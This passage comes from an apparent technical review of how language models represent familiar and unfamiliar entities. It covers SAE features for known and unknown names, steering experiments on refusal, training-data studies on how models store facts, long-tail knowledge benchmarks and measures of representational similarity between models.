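and the score for unknown entities is the reverse. A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To avoid features that work only for, say, films, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This gave them one known-entity feature and one unknown-entity feature for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise until about layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The two chosen features are in layers 13 and 15.

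The unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity feature is active on the real versions of these names. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity feature on 53%. In Llama, the figures were 13% and 76%. In both models, the unknown-entity feature was active on more of the new titles than the known-entity feature, but Gemma's missed almost half of them.

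Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only reflect how predictable a name's last token is. For example, "Submarine" is much easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise". They correlated the features' activations with the probability that the model had given to each token in ordinary web text. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature, values they call negligible.

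For the known-entity feature, this is too quick. A feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If we treat a feature as simply on or off, and it is on for a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{on}} - m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

where $m_{\text{on}}$ is the average probability of the tokens where the feature is on, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens. This feature is on for 0.6% of tokens, which makes the square root about 0.078. A correlation of 0.067 then means that the feature's tokens are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. Predictability may therefore explain part of what the known-entity feature detects, although it doesn't seem to explain the unknown-entity feature.

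### Making a model refuse or invent

Ferrando and colleagues tested the features' effects by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four types of entity, and could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's parameters so that no component could add anything to the residual stream along that direction, refusals fell sharply.

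Adding the known-entity direction had the opposite effect, but a smaller one. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the steered model invented an answer. Across the 100 questions, though, this steering reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama it didn't reduce them at all. Most of the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

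The additions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and their effect didn't grow steadily with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

Part of the effect seems to come through attention. In Gemma 2 2B, heads in layers 18 and 20 that carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. If so, the model would retrieve less about an unfamiliar name and also be more likely to refuse. The evidence is again uneven. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention significantly more than a random feature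 did in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B.

### From the base model to the chat model

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to produce a chat model that follows instructions. Ferrando and colleagues found their two features in Gemma's base model, using SAEs trained on that model, but the steering experiments used the chat model. Google trained only the chat model to admit ignorance. If a direction from the base model controls refusals in the chat model, the further training probably didn't have to create a way to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. It could connect refusal to a distinction the base model already made.

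If a distinction arises from predicting text, we might expect to find it in any model trained on text, whereas one that arises from a company's refusal training might exist only in that company's models. But the chat model starts as a copy of the base model, so finding the same direction in both is not evidence that separately trained models have it.

### Declining by default

The study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku connects Dallas to Austin also traced how the model declines to answer. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude refuses by default and answers only when something suppresses the refusal.

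The default comes from a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so they are on by default whatever the question is. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin activates nothing that could suppress the default. This arrangement makes sense because a model can only learn to recognise names it has seen.

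When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude answered that he plays chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". Other interventions failed, such as activating the unfamiliar-name features to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

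The features that suppress refusal are separate from those that supply the answer, so the first can be active without the second. Anthropic calls this a misfire. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which turned off the default refusal, but had no paper of his to retrieve and produced a plausible one. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of these features were active, and Claude said it couldn't name a paper.

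### Familiar names, stored facts and correct answers

A known-entity feature might track how familiar the name is, whether the model has facts about the entity, or whether its next answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues labeled an entity "known" if the model answered questions about it correctly, but those are mostly the entities whose names the model has often seen, so the labels can't distinguish between these possibilities. The Karpathy example does separate recognizing a name from knowing a particular answer, but it is a single prompt.

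A larger test comes from Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, who used four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test set had athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread over the neurons of one MLP block at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, one of the two measures is

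$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \quad \text{where } p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The inverse of the IPR is the effective number of active neurons. For example, if four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the IPR is 1/4.

The table shows how well the better of the two measures separates famous athletes from the others. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher on that measure than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns count the famous athletes the model described correctly in all five attempts, according to a strict judge that accepted no errors and a lenient one that allowed harmless omissions.

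| Bielik model | Famous or invented | Famous or obscure | Correct of 42, strict | Correct of 42, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model separates famous names from obscure ones almost perfectly, although it can't describe a single famous athlete without error. Recognition therefore can't depend on reliable recall of facts, but it might still depend on knowing a few. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented title, and one such addition was enough to fail the strict test.

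The Bielik models also barely used the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once. A model can have a nearly perfect signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer, presumably because its training never connected the signal to refusal.

Another way to separate familiarity from facts is to keep the entity fixed and change its name. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 500 entities, each under a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. The known-entity feature was more active for common names. Since the facts are the same under both names, the feature must respond at least partly to the name, or to how well the model connects that name with what it has stored. Common names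 also raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value recovered none, so the feature accompanies access to the facts but doesn't provide it.

A model may know a film well and still be wrong about its length, so its confidence in a particular answer has to be tested separately. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of this confidence in Gemma 2B, an earlier model. They excluded refusals and searched, at a token just before the reply, for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature is also active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but far below the scores for telling famous names from obscure ones.

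In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for the same purpose on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from three families. The probes used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and they did so better than the models' own statements of confidence. Probes trained on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. Some of this success may come from familiarity, because questions about famous things are easier.

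Comparing right and wrong answers only among famous entities removes that shortcut. Brzezinka did this for the 42 famous athletes. A probe reached 0.93 in the 11B model but only 0.58 in the 1.5B model, worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels. With 42 names, neither result is reliable. These experiments are good evidence that recognising a name and being about to answer correctly are different things inside a model, but they don't yet show that any signal tracks correctness independently of familiarity.

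### Does the model use these features?

Steering can show that a model responds to a direction, but not that the model normally relies on it. Che and Li first repeated the published experiment on Gemma 2 2B. On 800 entities held back from the original search, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

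They then set the feature, only at the last token of the name, to about the 95th percentile of the values it naturally takes. Refusals rose by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the feature to the value that steering produces, which is higher than any they had observed without intervention, raised refusals by 12 points. The published method, which also alters every token after the name, raised them by 46 points. Much of its effect therefore seems to come from changing the tokens just before the model's reply.

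Their main test swaps values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma declined to answer 27.7 points more often for the unknown ones. "Installing" means copying a value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's question, and the score is the share of the natural gap that this produces:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals about known entities}}{\text{natural gap in refusals}}.$$

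"Removing" copies in the opposite direction and measures how much of the gap disappears. Che and Li tested the two published features and a direction they calculated by subtracting the average hidden state of known entities from that of unknown ones.

| | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
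| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Setting the unknown-entity feature to its natural value raised refusals by only about 3.4 points, and none of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero. The test can detect real effects, since a set of 147 features that make verbs agree with their subjects in a small Pythia model scored about 0.95 both ways.

The average difference did better than either feature, so Gemma probably spreads familiarity over more than one SAE feature. Llama and Gemma have the same sort of signal but use it differently. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one produced almost as many refusals as unknown names usually get, but removing that value from an unknown name changed little, so Llama may also hold the information elsewhere. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, as we would expect if refusal depends on this direction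 together with something else.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) could perfectly separate real from invented names in Gemma 2 2B from layer 5 onwards. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but making it up to 50 times as strong didn't change the number of refusals. This may be because the feature is in layer 22, after the heads whose attention Ferrando and colleagues changed, and so comes too late to affect retrieval.

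Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction for detecting unfamiliar names and a direction for producing refusals. The cosine was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. It was almost identical before and after chat training, which they take as evidence that the gap between knowing and acting originates in the base model. But they built both directions from the output vectors of hand-picked words, and the two lists overlap. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while "It" appears with opposite signs. If all the words' vectors had equal length and were at right angles, the overlap alone would give

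$$\cos = \frac{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}-\frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11.$$

The measured value therefore may reflect little more than the choice of words. The failed interventions are better evidence.

### Detectors and their controls

A practical use for these signals is to warn users that an answer may be false. A detector for this purpose has to do more than separate famous names from invented ones, which can be very easy. Galeone and colleagues did that with 83% accuracy using only the length of the name's initial token vector, before the model had processed anything. Invented names like "Norlandia" consist of unusual pieces, so a detector can succeed by picking up odd spelling. Real but obscure names are a better control. Galeone and colleagues could also separate these from common names (with a score of 0.993), as Brzezinka did for the Bielik models.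 But Brzezinka's measure also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, so it probably responds in part to the names themselves.

Differences in question wording can also make a probe seem worse at generalising from people to places than it is. Brzezinka trained a probe on one type of entity and tested it on another, and the average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. The large drops all involved cities, but the questions about cities began with "What is" and the others with "Who is". With the same wording for both, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98.

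SAE features should also have to beat simpler methods. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated Ferrando and colleagues' search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary linear probe and 0.86 for the average difference. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove the feature is worse, but there is no sign that it is better. The feature's advantage is that a researcher can look at what else activates it.

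Vicentino also found that steering with the single feature did not make the model's refusals more accurate. Removing 200 selected features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but this was because the model's answers got worse. In an audit of the answers, wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and right answers fell from 8% to none. The larger effect is therefore not evidence of a mechanism for admitting ignorance, since a comparison with random features can establish that the selected features matter but not what they do.

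These controls are useful for judging *HalluSAE*, in which Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report detecting false answers in Gemma 2 9B better than existing methods do. They first look for layers where true and false answers diverge. There they rank the SAE features by how strongly each one favours the wrong answer's token over the right one's, keep the top 100 of 131,072, and train a probe on those. They call this causal detection, but none of these steps changes an activation to see whether the answer changes. The ranking can also pick out features for particular wrong answers rather than for error itself. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model says "Lyon", a feature for Lyon will rank highly. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem, but some of the 100 features may still represent common wrong answers. The detector may work well, but its accuracy isn't evidence that these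 features cause hallucinations.

A familiarity signal would also miss errors in which every name is famous, as when Claude wrongly credited a well-known paper to Karpathy. The task in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) suits such cases better. Its detectors score each entity a model writes as supported or hallucinated, so a famous title in the wrong place counts as an error.

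### One bit about every name

The known-entity feature is active on Michael Jordan, San Francisco and "Yellow Submarine" alike. Unlike an entity cell or the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it gives a general sign that the model has something to retrieve, but it can't indicate which entity the name refers to. Treated as on or off, it conveys at most one bit, while identifying one of the 34,734 entities in Ferrando's data takes about 15.

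Familiarity also differs from the attributes in the bundle because it depends on the model and its training text, whereas an attribute such as Paris being in France does not. If one model's training text covers Leo Barnhorst well and another's omits him, the first should represent him as familiar and the second as unfamiliar, and both would be right. Models trained on the same popular websites will mostly agree about which names are familiar, whether or not the features that carry this information correspond. This agreement could make two models look alike across a mixed list of famous and obscure names, even if their representations of any particular name had nothing in common.

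## How much text about a thing does a model need before it represents it?

A model's training text determines which names it recognizes and which facts it can retrieve. Under the narrower natural abstraction account, information about a thing ends up in a model when many separate texts about that thing each contain it. This is hard to test on real entities because famous things differ from obscure ones in many ways besides how much people write about them, and a model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have seen that exact question during training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing the entities.

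### A hundred thousand invented people

They made up 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program picked the first five at random, so Anya Briar Forger's employer can't be guessed from her name or university. The city of work is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence for each attribute, and chose each sentence from about 50 templates.

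Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The further training taught the model how to answer questions, but the model could only have learned the test answers from the biographies.

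When each person had one biography, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of an attribute from the preceding text correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biography. A model more than five times as large, trained for longer, still failed.

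The results were very different when the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Training lasted equally long in every case. We estimate from the number of training steps and the average biography length that the model processed roughly 540 biographies per person, either one biography repeated 540 times or five repeated about 108 times each. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the text rather than the amount.

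### Where the facts end up

Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes to find where in a biography the model could already predict each attribute. They placed the probes at six positions, one just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer did no better than chance until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first of these positions, before the text stated any of them.

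If the facts about a person always appear in the same order, the model can learn to predict the employer from the other facts instead of the name. For example, it can learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. This rule always works on the training text, but it doesn't help with a question that contains only a name. When the order varies, the name is the only thing that always comes before the employer, so the model has to connect the two.

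The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the researchers varied the wording and most of the order but always put the birth date before the birth city. Probes predicted the city much better after the date had appeared. So the early enrichment of names that researchers have found in many language models depends on how the training text presents the facts.

### Copies and descriptions

We can explain these results with natural latents if we again treat the texts as the parts. Copies of one biography share everything, including wording and order, so the natural latent over them is the biography itself. Five reworded and reordered biographies share little except the name and the six attributes, so the natural latent over them is roughly a list of those attributes. In each case, the model learned approximately what the texts share. Allen-Zhu and Li don't discuss natural latents, but their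 results are what we would expect from this account.

Copied texts therefore count as only one description. Rewritten ones are more useful, but they still aren't independent. If 500 journalists each rewrite the same press release, a model can more easily separate the facts from the wording, but any mistake in the press release will be in every version. The five biographies of Anya Briar Forger are like these rewrites, since one program wrote them all from the same six facts. The experiment is good evidence that variety helps a model separate a fact from its wording, but it doesn't test whether independent sources help a model tell facts from mistakes.

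### How much a model stores

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of information a model stores about such people. Leaving out the name and the city of work, and counting a choice of two pronouns, each person has

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits},$$

where the other numbers are the possible birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. If a model still has 10 bits of uncertainty about a typical person's attributes, it has stored 37.6 bits about them. The researchers added up these amounts, included a similar term for the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

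Each appearance of a fact in training, in whatever wording, counts as an exposure. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and after 100 exposures they stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 260 million parameters to store the facts about 10 million of these people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata.

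Models trained 1,000 times on the same biography of each person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, even though they could use almost none of those facts to answer questions. This is a mild version of the earlier case in which a model stores a fact in a form that no probe can find. The model could presumably recite Anya's biography from the beginning, including her employer, but neither a question nor a probe at her name would recover the employer. Two models could therefore store the same facts about her but differ greatly in how they can use them.

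The number of exposures a model needs also depends on the rest of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model stored about a set of people when seven eighths of the training text was biographies of 100 million others, most of whom appeared only once or twice. After 100 exposures to each person in the set, the model had stored about 20 times less about them than it did without the extra text. The loss fell to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000.

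When the extra text instead described only 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. Putting a special token at the start of the useful biographies reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. So there is no fixed number of texts after which a model will represent a hamlet, and ten good descriptions may be enough in one collection but far too few in another.

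### A plateau before the first fact

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied when during training a model learns facts of this kind, using similar biographies and a model with 44 million parameters. They generated a new biography each time a person came up and tested the model on sentence templates it had never seen used for that person, so memorising sentences wouldn't help.

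The model learned in three stages. It first learned which values each attribute can have. With 200 equally likely universities, this leaves $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of uncertainty about where a given person studied. Its performance then plateaued at the level expected of an ideal model that knows nothing about individuals. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

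The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, so the model must have seen roughly the same number of biographies per person by the time it left the plateau, regardless of how many people there were. One possible reason is that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the person's attributes stay the same.

Zucchet and colleagues propose a second reason for the plateau. Until attention carries information from the name to the position where the model makes its prediction, training mostly adjusts the wrong parts of the model. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch while supplying it with the attention weights of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau, even though it had seen no more biographies than usual, so the statistical reason can't be the whole explanation.

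As soon as the original model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about people who weren't in its training text. This suggests that learning to retrieve facts can itself produce hallucinations.

### Help from celebrities

Once a model has learned a mechanism for retrieving attributes from names, it can use that mechanism for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, although the model then learned more slowly about the people who appeared least. Training first on a small group and then on everyone gave better results than training on everyone throughout.

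Allen-Zhu and Li had found an example of this when they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the training text. The original people still had one biography each, with its sentences in a random order, but accuracy on questions about them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect, so the model needed varied examples of the same sort of text.

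Mixing questions into the training text from the beginning also helped. When the text included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, who had only one biography each.

A model can therefore form a usable representation of a person from a single description, if it has learned to do this from descriptions of other people and the description is repeated often enough in training. This makes the natural abstraction account harder to test, because two models may both represent an obscure village well even without redundant information about it.

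### Counting documents about real things

Real training text mixes copies, rewrites and independent reports, and most studies of such text count them together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to identify the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

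These counts include documents that don't answer the question. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer it, and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten counted documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact.

Kandpal and colleagues also counted every document that mentions the subject, whether or not it mentions the answer. Among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both the subject and the answer, this count didn't predict accuracy. A model could be trained on a thousand articles about Dante and still not learn where he was born if almost none of them mention Florence. This supports treating an entity as a collection of facts, each with its own degree of redundancy, which the natural abstraction account has to do for unique objects.

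People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on a full collection of text and one on the same collection without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. Both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the documents cause models to know the answers, but the experiment removed both copies and independent descriptions, so it doesn't show which of them the models needed.

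In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured an entity's popularity by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Even these scores probably include some guessing. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even for obscure things, presumably because names often give a clue.

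The two studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models would solve the problem. Mallen and colleagues found that size helped mainly with popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that it also helped with rare facts, but so slowly that BLOOM would need a quadrillion or a quintillion parameters to match people who could look at the source text. Their paper gives both figures in different places, which suggests that we should not rely much on such a long extrapolation.

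### How far newer models have moved the curve

Larger models released since then are still more accurate about popular entities than rare ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measured the accuracy of longer texts that models generated about entities. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones, while smaller Llama and Qwen models scored lower. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 19%, because a model that writes freely can leave out facts it would get wrong. But much of what GPT-5 writes about rare entities is evidently true.

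*Beyond Questions* (2026) measures both precision, the share of a model's statements about an entity that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that the model produces. It uses the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a measure of popularity and includes 200 entities at each of three popularity levels.

| | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular |
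|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4 produces fewer facts about obscure entities than about popular ones, but they are almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 also produces fewer facts about obscure entities, and a larger share of them are wrong. Llama 4 Scout recalls so little about even popular entities that popularity makes no visible difference. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) likewise concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rarely mentioned facts.

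A model can answer a question wrongly and still have learned something about the right answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that Mistral-7B answered wrongly with great confidence and measured where the right answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. The median rank was 6 on a test of mostly common facts and 42 on PopQA, where more than a third of the right answers weren't in the top 100. A rank of 42 is high in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but a model could rank the right answer that highly just by knowing that it is an occupation, without knowing anything about the person. These ranks may therefore overstate what the model has learned about obscure entities.

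### When does an entity get its own feature?

A sparse autoencoder needs a larger dictionary to have features for rarer things. Templeton and colleagues estimate that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features, meaning features that are active at least occasionally. About 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. By the same rule, that dictionary should have features for things that occur at least once in roughly 12 million tokens.

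This threshold applies to the autoencoder rather than to Claude. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and one that is rarely active does little to reduce its error, however much information Claude has about the thing it represents. The autoencoder's training text may also contain a different mix of topics from Claude's.

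### One model at a time

These experiments show that exposure to varied descriptions can build a usable representation of an entity. They don't show that two models will build the same one, because each experiment measures what happens inside a single model. Different models might learn many of the same facts because they were trained on similar text. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts.

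Models can also store the same facts in different places. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP block from a GPT-2-type model and trained it on the biographies. After 1,000 exposures, it stored about as much per parameter as the ordinary version. A model can therefore learn who employs Anya Briar Forger without having any MLP neurons to store that fact in.

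## How is agreement between two models measured, and what can a high score hide?

To compare how two models represent entities, researchers give both models the same list of names and save one hidden state per name from each. They can't compare the two sets of vectors number by number, because the sets may have different numbers of dimensions or differ by a rotation. Any measure of agreement therefore has to be unaffected by some differences between the models, and the common measures vary in which differences those are.

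### Four measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. A list of 100 entities has 4,950 pairs, so each model supplies 4,950 distances. If $d^A_{ij}$ is the distance between entities $i$ and $j$ in model A, then

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}_{i<j}\left(d^A_{ij},\, d^B_{ij}\right).$$

The correlation can be Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their ranks. With straight-line distances, we can rotate, shift or uniformly enlarge either model's vectors without changing the score. Spearman's correlation also stays the same if the distances change but keep their order.

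*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of model A's vectors with one row per entity, after subtracting each column's average, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. We get the same number by computing the dot product of every pair of entities in each model and taking the cosine between the two resulting tables, so CKA is a close relative of RSA. According to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), rotation and uniform scaling don't affect CKA, but other invertible linear changes do, such as stretching one direction more than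 the rest.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the entities closest to each one. If $N^A_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ entities nearest to $i$ in model A, and there are $n$ entities, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}.$$

This score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, on their order, or on how a model arranges everything outside the neighbourhood.

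Researchers can also fit a matrix $M$ that turns model B's vectors into model A's as closely as possible, by minimising $\lVert X - YM\rVert_F^2$. Procrustes analysis allows $M$ only to rotate and reflect, while linear predictivity allows any matrix and so doesn't count stretching or shearing as disagreement. A linear map can also discard information, so the result depends on which model's vectors are used to predict the other's. In the earlier table of four cities, a linear map turns model A's vectors into model B's exactly, but the best map back recovers only two thirds of the variation in A. A matrix that takes 4,096 numbers as input can fit almost any arrangement of 1,000 entities perfectly, so researchers have to fit it on some entities and test it on others.

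### Two rivers and two composers

Johann Strauss wrote *The Blue Danube*, and Smetana wrote *Vltava*, about the river that flows through Prague. Suppose model A puts the Danube at (0, 0), the Vltava at (1, 0), Strauss at (0, 2) and Smetana at (1, 2), with each composer directly above his river. Model B is identical except that the composers are swapped.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
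| Danube and Vltava | 1 | 1 |
| Strauss and Smetana | 1 | 1 |
| Danube and Strauss | 2 | 2.24 |
| Vltava and Smetana | 2 | 2.24 |
| Danube and Smetana | 2.24 | 2 |
| Vltava and Strauss | 2.24 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation between the two models is about 0.94 across all six pairs, but −1 across the four pairs of a river and a composer. The high score comes almost entirely from the models agreeing that rivers differ from composers. It hides their complete disagreement about which composer is closer to which river.

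CKA is also 0.94, or exactly 16/17. The vertical direction, which separates the kinds, has four times the spread of the horizontal one. CKA in effect squares the spreads, so the vertical direction gets 16/17 of the weight. Nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1, because each river's nearest neighbour is the other river and each composer's is the other composer. With $k=2$ it falls to 0.5, below the 0.67 expected from random neighbours. The best linear map gets the kinds right but puts both composers at the same point, halfway between their true positions, yet it recovers 80% of the variation.

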